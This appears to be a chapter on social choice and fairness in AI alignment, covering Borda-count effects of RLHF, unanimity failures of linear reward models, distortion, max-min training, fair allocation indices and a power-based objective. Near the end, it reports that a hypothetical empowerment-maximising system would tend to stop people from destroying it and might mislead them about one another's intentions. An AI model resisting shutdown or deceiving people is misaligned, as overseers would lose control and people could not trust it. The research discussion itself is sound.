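Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that the pooled scores rank answers by a voting rule called Borda count if the reward model can give any answer any score and people compare all pairs equally often. An answer's Borda count here is its average share of wins against the other answers.

Suppose 100 people rank three answers, one brief, one full and one funny. Fifty-five rank them brief, full, funny; 35 rank them full, funny, brief; and 10 rank them funny, full, brief.

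| Answer | Prefer it to the brief one | Prefer it to the full one | Prefer it to the funny one | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Full | 45% | | 90% | 67.5% | 0.36 |
| Funny | 45% | 10% | | 27.5% | −0.80 |

Most people like the brief answer best, but the full answer gets the highest score. The fitted scores imply that 59% of people prefer the full answer to the brief one, but only 45% do. The method can miss an answer that beats every other one head-to-head, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) still lists as a known weakness.

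The full answer wins because the Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show, averages each answer's position in people's individual rankings. Replacing the brief answer with the full one moves 55 people down one place in their rankings, 10 people up one place and 35 people up two, for 80 places gained and 55 lost. The pooled score puts everyone on a common scale, on which one place in a ranking counts the same for each person. Relative utilitarianism bases its common scale on people's choices between gambles instead.

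The winner also depends on which answers are compared. Without the funny answer, the brief one would win by 55 to 45. People can gain by misreporting their preferences. If 30 of the 55 people who like the brief answer best claimed to like the full one least, the brief answer would get the highest score.

The match with the Borda count is not exact in practice. According to a textbook chapter, Stanford's *Aggregation*, developers may show people some types of answers, such as long or controversial ones, more often than others, and different groups of people may judge different pairs. Both affect the ranking, so the developer may be using a voting rule that nobody has described.

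Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a company's chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of the company's customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers the well-being of 80% of students by 1 unit each and raises that of the other 20% by 10. Including it would raise well-being by 1.2 units on average, but 80% of students prefer answers without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

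The paper proves that no method can always rank answers by average utility using only data on which of two answers each person prefers. Calling this a failure assumes that one student's 10 and another's 1 are on the same scale. Someone who rejects such comparisons can still object to the outcome, because the students who miss out have less money.

### An answer that everyone prefers can score lower

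If everyone prefers one answer to another, the Borda count always ranks it higher. But a reward model cannot store a separate score for every possible answer, so it has to calculate scores from an answer's features, in the simplest case as a weighted sum. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-fitting weighted sum can go against a unanimous preference, even if each person's own preferences also come from a weighted sum of the same features.

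The following example needs only four answers, like a simpler construction in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026). For 80% of people, one point of accuracy makes up for 20 extra words, so they rank the answers A, B, D, C. The other 20% just want short answers, so they rank them D, C, B, A.

| Answer | Words | Accuracy (out of 100) | Fitted score |
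|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,100 | 90 | 1.78 |
| B | 600 | 90 | 1.09 |
| C | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| D | 90 | 41 | −0.006 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but C scores higher. The best fit adds about 0.14 points for every 100 words and 0.08 for every 10 points of accuracy. D is 10 words shorter and slightly more accurate, so it loses more for its length than it gains for its accuracy.

Hollender and Kraiczy explain this as a limited budget for the size of the weights. If everyone agreed about everything, the weights could grow until they fitted every comparison. Here, large weights would make the choices of the 20% look almost impossible, so the best-fitting weights are small and mainly capture the large differences between answers. C and D are so similar that ranking them wrongly barely worsens the fit.

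The error in the example is tiny, and these theorems show that such errors can happen but not how often. The cause is still worrying, because the conflict has nothing to do with fairness. When the transfer principle conflicted with the Pareto principle, the planner gave up one to keep the other. Here the developer violates a unanimous preference, and the only benefit is a simpler formula.

Ge and colleagues proposed a different rule, which counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority vote and then fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the answer with the most wins among those that a linear score could put there without violating a unanimous preference. The rule also follows the majority on every pair whenever a linear score can do so. In the example, it would rank the answers A, B, D, C.

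Developers may prefer to keep the usual training method, so Hollender and Kraiczy asked whether the problem could be fixed within it. A more flexible formula is not enough, because unanimity can still fail with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks whose weights are bounded. Better data can help in theory. If the differences between compared answers are spread evenly across all directions and are all the same size, the best linear score respects unanimity under suitable assumptions, though it may still go against the majority.

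Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, let each answer's score deviate from the linear formula by some amount, called slack. They look for the smallest total slack needed to satisfy unanimity and, where majorities do not form a cycle, majority preferences. If this total is zero, a linear score can satisfy both conditions by itself. In the worst case, for a fixed gap between scores, the total grows with the square of the number of answers. They also found an easily corrected mistake in the proof by Ge and colleagues.

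Slack helps only with answers that people have already compared, because a new answer's score has only the linear part. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed a second method that also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On one real dataset, the linear scores from this method violated the two conditions 16% less often than those from the usual Bradley–Terry fit.

### How far the result can fall short of average welfare

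A system can respect unanimity and still serve people badly on average. Gölz and colleagues measure this shortfall by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility the system could have achieved to the average utility it does achieve. A distortion of 3 means that people may get only a third of the average utility that was possible.

AI systems that learn from many people's feedback are trained on the assumption that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. She chooses x over y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))), where u is her own utility function. The number β is the same for everyone and determines how consistently people choose the option they like better.

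Some distortion is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose β is 5 and one answer has a utility of 1 for 20% of people and 0 for everyone else. Every other answer has a utility of 0 for that minority and 0.1 for the remaining 80%. The minority almost always chooses its favourite, while the majority chooses against it only about 62% of the time. As a result, every pair of answers splits people almost exactly 50:50. Nobody could tell from these choices which answer the minority favours, although its average utility is 0.20 and that of each other answer is 0.08.

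The paper compares the standard method with Nash learning from human feedback. This alternative does not use scores. It looks for a mix of answers that would win at least half of the comparisons with any other mix the system could produce. These are the guarantees when β is large:

| Method | Distortion if the model can change freely | Distortion if it must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
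| Standard method | At least about β, at most a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or have no limit |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About β/2 | At least about β/2 |

The standard method can do so much worse in the last column because it may learn most about answers the model hardly ever gives. For example, suppose β is again 5 and 97% of people value an excellent answer at 1, a decent one at 0.2 and a strange one at 0. The other 3% value the strange answer at 1 and the other two at 0.

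If nearly all comparisons involve the excellent answer, the strange answer gets a higher score than the decent one, because it beats the excellent answer 3.6% of the time and the decent one only 3.2%. This matters if the original model almost never writes the excellent answer and the new model must stay close to the original. Training will then favour the strange answer, although its average utility is 0.03, compared with 0.19 for the decent one.

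These results favour Nash learning, at least in worst cases, but they depend on a strong assumption about comparability. Because β is the same for everyone, the model assigns larger differences in utility to people who choose more consistently. If Vera reads every answer carefully and Walt often clicks at random, the model represents Vera as caring more, and her preferences count for more in the average. Giving Walt a smaller β would fit his choices just as well and imply that he cares as much as she does.

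### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tries to help whichever group does worst instead of maximizing the average reward. To sort people into groups, the method starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that best predicts her choices. It then retrains each model on its own group's choices, and repeats the assignment and retraining until the groups stop changing. Finally, it trains the language model in rounds, each time finding the group whose reward is currently lowest and training the model to raise that reward.

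One test of the method used two groups of simulated users. With ten times as many users in the majority as in the minority, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. The trained language models then answered 50 prompts. For one pair of groups, the model trained on the single reward beat the original model 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. With max-min training, these figures were 57.5% and 60%. The results show that the method can work, but they provide little evidence about real people because the test was small and GPT-4 both simulated the users and judged the answers.

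To find the worst-off group, the program must compare one group's reward with another's. But people's choices do not determine the level of a Bradley–Terry score. Adding 5 to all of a group's scores leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the formula predicts the same choices.

Suppose one group scores a formal answer 2 and a friendly one 0, while the other scores them 0 and 1. If we ignore the penalty for moving away from the original model, max-min training produces a system that gives the formal answer a third of the time, so both groups have an average reward of 0.67. Adding 1 to all of the second group's scores doesn't change anyone's preferences, but the system should then give the formal answer two-thirds of the time. If we add 2 instead, it should never give the friendly answer.

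The algorithm in the paper's main text compares the fitted rewards without adjusting them, so the arbitrary level at which each reward model settles can decide which group receives priority. A developer could remove this arbitrariness by setting every group's reward for the original model to zero. The rewards would then measure gains over the original model, which is a poor basis for equal claims if that model already favours one group. The size of the rewards would also still depend on how consistently each group chooses.

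The win rates in the test avoid the problem of levels. They only measure how often a group prefers the new model's answers to the old one's, so adding a constant to the group's scores doesn't change them. But they still have the problem of the status quo.

Prioritizing the worst-off group is also different from prioritizing the worst-off person. Each group's reward model still pools its members' choices in the usual way, so someone with unusual tastes can do badly in a group that does well.

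Later work has mainly dealt with other problems. *MPO* (2025) criticises max-min training as unstable and computationally demanding, since it requires several reward models, and proposes a way of mixing preferences after training that needs less computation. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies distortion for separate groups.

### Choosing the rule openly

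Developers cannot avoid combining people's preferences, but they can choose the rule deliberately. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual training method combines preferences in an opaque or flawed way. They want developers to decide explicitly whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the replies. They expect this to make systems fairer, more accurate on factual questions because diverse groups overlook less, and more widely accepted.

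They illustrate how much the rule matters with 23 voters and three options:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

C wins under the Borda count, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. A wins if we eliminate C, which has the fewest first choices, and then vote between the other two. Majorities also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If we drop the narrowest majority, 12 to 11 for A over B, then B wins. A developer who uses the standard method in effect chooses C, perhaps without knowing that there were alternatives.

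Conitzer and colleagues also suggest changing the options people choose between. Any single answer to a controversial question, for instance, will leave out considerations that matter to one side, so people could instead choose a mix of answers, or a few answers that the system presents together. Developers could decide whom to ask by borrowing methods for selecting representative citizens' assemblies.

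This is a good case for openness, but it does not settle which rule developers should choose. Voting theory also does not usually account for who already has less, whereas the fairness approach does.

### Judgements about answers are not reports of interests

Another objection is that the people who compare answers are often not saying what is good for them. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers ask them which answer best meets a criterion, such as being helpful or unbiased, and then call the replies preferences. Someone may choose a polite refusal over bomb-building instructions because she does not want anyone to see the instructions. The Stanford chapter calls such preferences "nosy" and considers them ubiquitous in content moderation. It adds that even people who express their own preferences may choose differently when tired.

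When two people judge an answer by a common standard, such as accuracy, and disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The developer should weigh their judgements as evidence and has no reason to share out the errors fairly between them. Ge and colleagues accept that fitting a single score suits this case, but argue that people also disagree because they have different values.

Judging by norms does not remove the need for a rule, because norms conflict too. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about avoiding harm. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers:

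| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Correctly identifies the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Both | 25% | 68% |
| Both, with cautious scoring | 13% | 66% |

Cautious scoring used a model trained to estimate a range of scores for each answer, then took the low end, which penalises answers that do well by one criterion and badly by the other. In the third row, the balance between the two criteria depends partly on how many comparisons of each kind the developer collected.

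Hollender and Kraiczy propose treating the norms as the voters. Unanimity is then more useful, because a few norms agree on a pair of answers more often than thousands of people do. An answer that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another should clearly score higher. But treating the voters alike is harder to justify, because helpfulness and honesty have no claims to anything, unlike Ann and Bob, who have equal claims to a stock of fruit.

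The objection also limits what a developer can do with existing data. The fairness approach requires data on how each person ranks outcomes for herself. Existing comparisons seldom reveal this, because people are comparing answers to other people's questions by the company's criteria.

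## Choosing an objective for a system that serves many people

Even if a developer had data on how each user ranks their own outcomes, she would still need an objective, a rule for judging which of the system's policies is best for all its users together. The rankings that economists developed for goods and incomes can provide one if she decides what the system divides, what an equal share is, which index compares users, and how much priority the worst-off get.

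The rankings and the theorems behind them come from the literature on fair allocation, which was not written with AI systems in mind. Applying these four questions to such a system extends that literature, and the numerical examples below are invented.

### Sharing hours between three groups

Each week, a research service has 90 hours of computing on its AI system and 90 hours of review by human experts. Three equally large groups use it. Modellers value an hour of computing as much as two of review, and editors value an hour of review as much as two of computing. Testers need the two in equal amounts and have no use for extra hours of either. For x hours of computing and y hours of review, the utilities of modellers, editors and testers are 2x + y, x + 2y and min(x, y), respectively. These utilities only represent how each group ranks combinations of computing and review.

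The service divides hours. If the groups have equal claims, an equal share is 30 hours of each kind. The developer compares groups by the endowment-equivalent index, the fraction of all the hours that a group would find as good as its bundle, and applies leximin. She can choose between three policies:

| Policy | Modellers' computing and review | Editors' computing and review | Testers' computing and review | Indices |
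|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| Q | 50 and 10 | 10 and 50 | 30 and 30 | 0.407, 0.407, 0.333 |
| R | 45 and 9 | 9 and 45 | 36 and 36 | 0.367, 0.367, 0.400 |

Under R, for example, the modellers' bundle gives them a utility of 99, and all the hours together would give them 270, so their index is 99/270, or 0.367. Leximin ranks R first because R's lowest index is higher than any other option's. Q comes second because it ties with P for the testers and is better for everyone else. If the developer adds the indices instead, Q wins by 1.148 to 1.133.

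A developer who cared only about inequality would choose P, although all three groups prefer R. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns engineers about this mistake. The Gini index, a common measure of inequality, rates costs of 3 each for two people as better than costs of 1 and 2, although both people have lower costs in the second outcome.

If the developer could choose any allocation, she could do better than R by giving the modellers 54 hours of computing, the editors 54 hours of review and the testers 36 hours of each. Each group's share would then be worth 0.4 to it. The ranking is useful when existing contracts or software limit her to P, Q and R.

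### How each answer affects the result

The choice of R is fragile, first because it depends on what counts as part of the endowment. Suppose the service owns another 18 hours of computing that no policy can use. If the developer includes them in the endowment, Q ranks first, because the modellers' index under R falls to 0.324 while the lowest index under Q is still 0.333. R ranks first only if the reference basket contains between about 0.87 and 1.15 hours of computing for each hour of review.

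The equal share depends on who has claims. If there are ten modellers, five editors and five testers, and each person has an equal claim, the modellers are worst off under every policy. Each modeller's bundle is worth 0.041 of the endowment under Q and 0.037 under R, so Q ranks first. In a commercial service, customers who have paid more may have larger claims.

Changing the index can have the same effect. The egalitarian Walrasian ordering, which values bundles at market-like prices, scores Q at 0.306, R at 0.275 and P at 0.25. At equal prices, the modellers and editors are worse off than the testers under all three policies, and both groups do best under Q.

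Finally, the developer must decide how much priority to give the worse-off. She can give them finite priority by adding up the inverses of the indices and choosing the policy with the lowest total. Q still has the lower total, at 7.91 to R's 7.95. If she instead adds the inverses of the cubes, which gives low indices more weight, R has the lower total, at 56.2 to Q's 56.6. A developer who chooses R must therefore defend both the endowment-equivalent index and a fairly strong priority for the worst-off.

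### Ratings on different scales

Suppose the developer skips the index and uses the utilities as if they were comparable ratings. If the testers then multiply all their ratings by ten, their preferences remain the same, but the best policy may change:

| What the developer maximises | Best policy with the original ratings | Best policy after the testers multiply theirs by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of ratings | Q (250, against 234 for R) | R (558, against 520 for Q) |
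| Lowest rating | R (36, against 30 for Q) | Q (110, against 99 for R) |
| Product of ratings | Q | Q |
| Sum of indices | Q | Q |
| Lowest index | R | R |

The indices stay the same because the testers' ratings of their own bundle and of the whole endowment both grow tenfold. The ranking by the product also stays the same, but the product is not purely ordinal. If the testers squared their ratings, the product would favour R, while the indices would not change.

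*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) finds the same weakness in a standard measure of what a group loses when its members each pursue their own interests. The measure divides the highest possible total payoff by the total in the worst equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. In the paper's two-player example, tripling one player's payoffs raises the ratio from 1.5 to 1.625, even though it doesn't change how anyone plays. A ratio based on products instead of totals stays at 2.25.

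Hall and colleagues build their design method around this problem. They write for engineers who automate the sharing of road space, water or electricity. The designer first decides which comparisons between people she can defend, which determines the kind of rule she may use. As in the earlier work on comparable utilities, she can protect the worst-off if she can compare only levels, and use a weighted sum if she can compare only gains. If she can measure each person's gains but has no common scale, she maximises the product of their gains over a benchmark, such as receiving no service.

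For instance, a grid operator sometimes has to limit the output of people's solar panels. If each lost unit harms every owner equally, the operator should use the sum and minimise the total loss. If the harm per unit differs between owners and nobody can verify it, the operator should use the product.

This recipe makes the designer state her assumptions, but it doesn't show her how to compare people who have only ordinal preferences. It also relies on a benchmark, whereas the fairness approach relies on an endowment. If the benchmark is no service at all, the product of gains favours Q. If the developer measured gains from the equal split, it would favour R, because the testers gain nothing under Q. Hall and colleagues would not allow the equal split as a benchmark, since they require one that is worse for everyone than every other feasible outcome.

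They also keep a form of Arrow's independence condition, relaxed only to admit the benchmark, because they worry that people could otherwise manipulate the ranking through irrelevant alternatives. This worry is partly justified for the endowment-equivalent index. Adding or removing policies does not change how the others compare, as long as the endowment stays the same. But if the modellers falsely claim to value both kinds of hours equally, their reported index under R drops to 0.3, and leximin now selects Q, which they prefer. The developer therefore needs evidence of preferences that the groups cannot easily distort.

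They also observe that an automated system makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, which gives it more ways to be fair. If the service alternates weekly between Q and R, the indices over two weeks are 0.387 for modellers and editors and 0.367 for testers. Leximin ranks this above using R every week because the lowest index is the same but only one group has it instead of two.

### Users who come and go

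A service may gain and lose users, and its stock of hours may change. To compare one year with another, the developer needs a fixed reference basket and a rule for populations of different sizes. Fleurbaey and Tadenuma's universal social orderings apply leximin to populations of equal size and come in two versions, which handle unequal sizes differently.

Relative leximin copies each population until both have the same size. To compare a group of three users with a group of four, the developer makes four copies of the first and three of the second, then applies leximin to the two groups of twelve.

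Critical-level leximin instead adds imaginary people to the smaller population. It gives each of them a situation at the critical level, the level at which adding a person makes things neither better nor worse.

Suppose three users have indices of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.4, and a fourth joins with 0.3 without affecting the others. Relative leximin ranks the result as worse because the lowest index falls. An operator who used it as an objective could therefore improve the service's record by expelling its worst-off user. With a critical level of 0.2, adding the fourth user counts as an improvement, but with a critical level of 0.5 it makes the result worse.

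The two methods cannot be combined. Take two users at 0.2 and 0.4, and suppose that adding someone at some level z makes the group neither better nor worse. If copying the whole group also makes no difference, a group with two people at each of 0.2, z and 0.4 must be as good as one with three people at each of 0.2 and 0.4. But leximin never ranks these groups equally, because it ranks the first higher if z is above 0.2 and the second higher otherwise.

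Fleurbaey and Tadenuma show that if people unaffected by a change never influence the ranking, the critical level must be the same for every population. They do not specify this level, because their model describes people's lives in too little detail to show when another life is worth adding. For a service, a natural candidate is what the newcomer would have without the service, although this differs between people and may itself be unfair.

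The choice of index depends on which transfers count as acceptable. Suppose a balanced transfer from a richer to a poorer person never makes things worse when everyone's bundle has the same proportions as the reference basket. Together with the other conditions, this leads to the endowment-equivalent index for that basket. A similar condition about what people would buy at fixed prices leads to the money metric instead.

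Their orderings can also rank policies that change people's tastes, which is risky for a system that talks to its users. If the service persuaded the modellers that an hour of computing is as good as five hours of review, their index under R would rise from 0.367 to 0.433 even if they received nothing more. The developer could judge policies by people's earlier preferences, but she would then also ignore what they had learned from using the service.

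### One behaviour for all users

The method fits less well when the system behaves the same way towards everyone, because there are no separate bundles to compare. Equal budgets and common utility scales are possible substitutes. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) offers another, in which the developer first chooses the effects on people's welfare and then works out which model would produce them.

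The paper assumes that each person values an answer by a weighted sum of its features. A person's welfare from a model is how much better for her, on average, the model's choices between two answers are than random choices. The paper summarises each model by its impact, a list of numbers showing how far the model moves answers towards each feature. A person's welfare is then the sum of these numbers, weighted by how much she values each feature. The possible impacts form a convex set with flat sides, so finding the highest total welfare is a standard optimisation problem. Each impact inside the set corresponds to exactly one setting of the model, apart from differences that never affect an answer.

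Suppose a chatbot has three users and must choose between a long and a short answer for half of all questions. For the other half, it must decide whether to cite sources. Two users prefer long answers by 2 points, the third prefers short ones by 2.5 points, and everyone prefers sources by 1 point. The chatbot therefore always cites its sources, but the share of long answers depends on the rule:

| Rule | Long answers | Welfare of each of the first two users | Welfare of the third user | Long answers if the third user's ratings are ten times as large |
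|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | 0.75 | −0.375 | 0% |
| Highest total with nobody below zero | 70% | 0.45 | 0 | 25% |
| A random user decides each question | 67% | 0.42 | 0.04 | 67% |

The second rule sets a welfare floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such floors have the same effect as giving extra weight in the total to the people who would otherwise fall below them. A floor at zero, the level each person gets under random choice, needs no common scale, because multiplying someone's ratings by ten does not change whether they are above or below it. But the developer still maximises a sum above the floor, which is why the share of long answers falls from 70% to 25%. Setting the floor at the highest level that everyone could reach would protect the worst-off person, but the developer would have to compare people's ratings directly.

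Under the third rule, the size of a user's ratings doesn't affect the result, and nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences. It seems the closest of the three to equality of resources, because each user has an equal share of the decisions. Total welfare can be arbitrarily far below the best possible if a few people care much more than everyone else, although this objection relies on comparing how much different people care.

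Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the standard training method resembles the third rule. If the training questions are typical of those the model receives in use, and the model picks between answers with the probabilities its scores imply, its average effect is the same as letting a randomly chosen labeller decide each question. Whoever selects the labellers therefore also decides how influence is shared.

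They also tested their rules on data about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models. The last dataset covered 2,387 people. Some of them did worse than under random choice, whether the model maximised total welfare, used standard training or let a random person decide. Floors prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floors rose. Most of this loss came from protecting a small number of people.

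These results show how the rules differ, but they may not measure people's welfare. Someone who says which patient should get a kidney is making a moral judgement and will probably never need the kidney herself. The method also cannot protect interests that the chosen features leave out. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the weights and floors, which they consider a question of governance.

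### Comparing what people are able to do

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) compares people by their power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of possible goals, instead of using ratings or preferences. The system needs a model of how people would act given each goal, but it does not need to know which goals they actually have.

For each possible goal, the system estimates the chance that a person would reach it, with a discount for delay. It squares these chances, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum. Someone who can reliably reach any one of four goals has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. Someone with a 50% chance of reaching whichever of the four she chooses has 0 bits, the same as someone with a single certain option. Heitzig and Potham suggest squaring but allow any exponent above 1, so that reliable options count for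 more.

To combine people's power I₁, I₂, …, Iₙ, the system computes

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ))

where a higher ξ gives more priority to people with little power. If a person can choose between K certain outcomes, her term in the sum is K^(−ξ). For ξ = 1 and ξ = 3, this is the same as adding inverses and inverse cubes in the service example. With ξ = 3, taking away one person's last choice, so that she has one option instead of two, cannot be made up for by giving unlimited power to seven others who also had two options. Giving it to eight others could make up for it. The priority is strong but not absolute.

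The formula follows from conditions much like those in welfare economics. One is that adding someone with unlimited power makes no difference. Another is that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement. The system will therefore tend to split money equally between two people if each person's power in bits rises in proportion to her money.

An objective that ignores people's actual goals has some advantages. Users cannot gain by exaggerating their preferences, and the system gains nothing by persuading them to want something else. The objective can also include anyone in the system's model of the world, even people who don't use the system.

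But maximizing the power objective can rule out a change that everyone wants. Suppose that an hour of either kind in the research service gives anyone access to the same number of goals. Under P, every group has 60 hours, while under R the groups have 54, 54 and 72. The power objective then ranks P above R for every value of ξ, although all three groups prefer R. The same difficulty arises when a planner compares menus without asking what people want from them. As a possible remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest letting the system gradually learn which goals people are likely to have and give those goals more weight.

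The result also depends on which goals the system lists. If it counts reaching the same city by two different trains as two goals, people near the station appear more powerful. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals and the level of detail in the model could both cause errors.

Heitzig and Potham worked out on paper how such a system would behave in simple situations. It would limit the number of options to avoid overwhelming people, though perhaps not by much. For someone who picks the option she wants 95% of the time when there are two, their formula gives about 18 options, from which she would pick the right one only 53% of the time. The system would ask people to confirm orders that might be mistakes, and would usually let them pause the system. But it would tend to prevent them from destroying it, and it might mislead them about each other's intentions if this helped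 more of them reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham call for thorough independent testing before anyone relies on the approach.

Hall and colleagues let the designer choose a comparison between people that she can defend, Wojtowicz and colleagues infer the strength of people's preferences from their choices, and Heitzig and Potham count everyone's possible goals in the same way. Only Heitzig and Potham's method provides its own basis for comparing people, and it does so by ignoring their preferences. The fairness approach uses people's preferences but requires something that they have equal claims to.

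### People who do not use the system

Many of the people a system affects are not its users. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it takes account of everyone it affects. For example, a social network's recommendation system may meet its operator's goal of holding users' attention but harm others by increasing political polarisation. A system may even serve a whole company well, including its workers and suppliers, at the expense of everyone else.

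The endowment-equivalent index is a poor guide to the treatment of outsiders. A person who receives no computing or review has an index of zero. If the developer includes her, leximin prioritizes giving her hours she may have no claim to. If the developer leaves her out, the ranking ignores any harm to her.

Equivalent income could include such harms by using a life without them as the reference. Suppose Tess has €30,000 and would pay at most €1,000 to stop a system from monitoring her, so her equivalent income is €29,000. The developer can then compare Tess with users of the system, but must now consider people's whole economic situations, not just the hours they receive.

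This works for moderate inconveniences but seems wrong for serious ones. If Tess were rich, leximin would allow the monitoring whenever it slightly benefited someone poorer. But her complaint is that nobody should monitor her without her consent, however much money she has. Discrimination and deception raise the same problem, because neither is part of a shared resource that the developer could divide more equally.

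Rights are a better way to deal with such harms. The developer can first exclude policies that violate anyone's rights and then rank the rest by fairness. This resembles a welfare floor, except that the limit applies to what the system does to a person rather than to how well off she is overall. The developer must still decide which harms are serious enough to exclude a policy and which to weigh against benefits.

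### How much a partial ranking can settle

Korinek and Balwit doubt that a developer can obtain a complete social ranking. Citing Arrow's theorem, they argue that people's preferences do not generally determine what society should prefer. They conclude that AI systems should follow a partial ranking, containing only judgements that people agree or nearly agree on. They consider rights a common way of expressing such judgements, because rights settle some questions and leave many others open. Larger groups tend to agree on less, so the ranking has more gaps for humanity than for a single town.

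The endowment-equivalent index produces a complete ranking for the research service from ordinal preferences alone, so Arrow's theorem is not a sufficient reason to give up on one. But people who disagree about Q and R can also disagree about the index, the endowment and the priority given to the worst-off, and different reasonable choices favour different policies.

The service's developer can still use a partial ranking to rule out P without settling the disputes about the index. P ranks last under each of the fairness rankings above, whichever index or degree of priority she chooses, and no group prefers it to Q or R.

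It would not help her choose between Q and R. Korinek and Balwit accept that society may deliberately leave some choices to a system's operator, such as how to design a product. They want institutions to decide where people are in real conflict, and see this as one of the main tasks of AI governance. Until institutions do so, the service must still allocate its hours every week, so in practice the operator will decide whether the modellers and editors or the testers get more. She could alternate between Q and R, but she would have to justify that choice to all three groups too.
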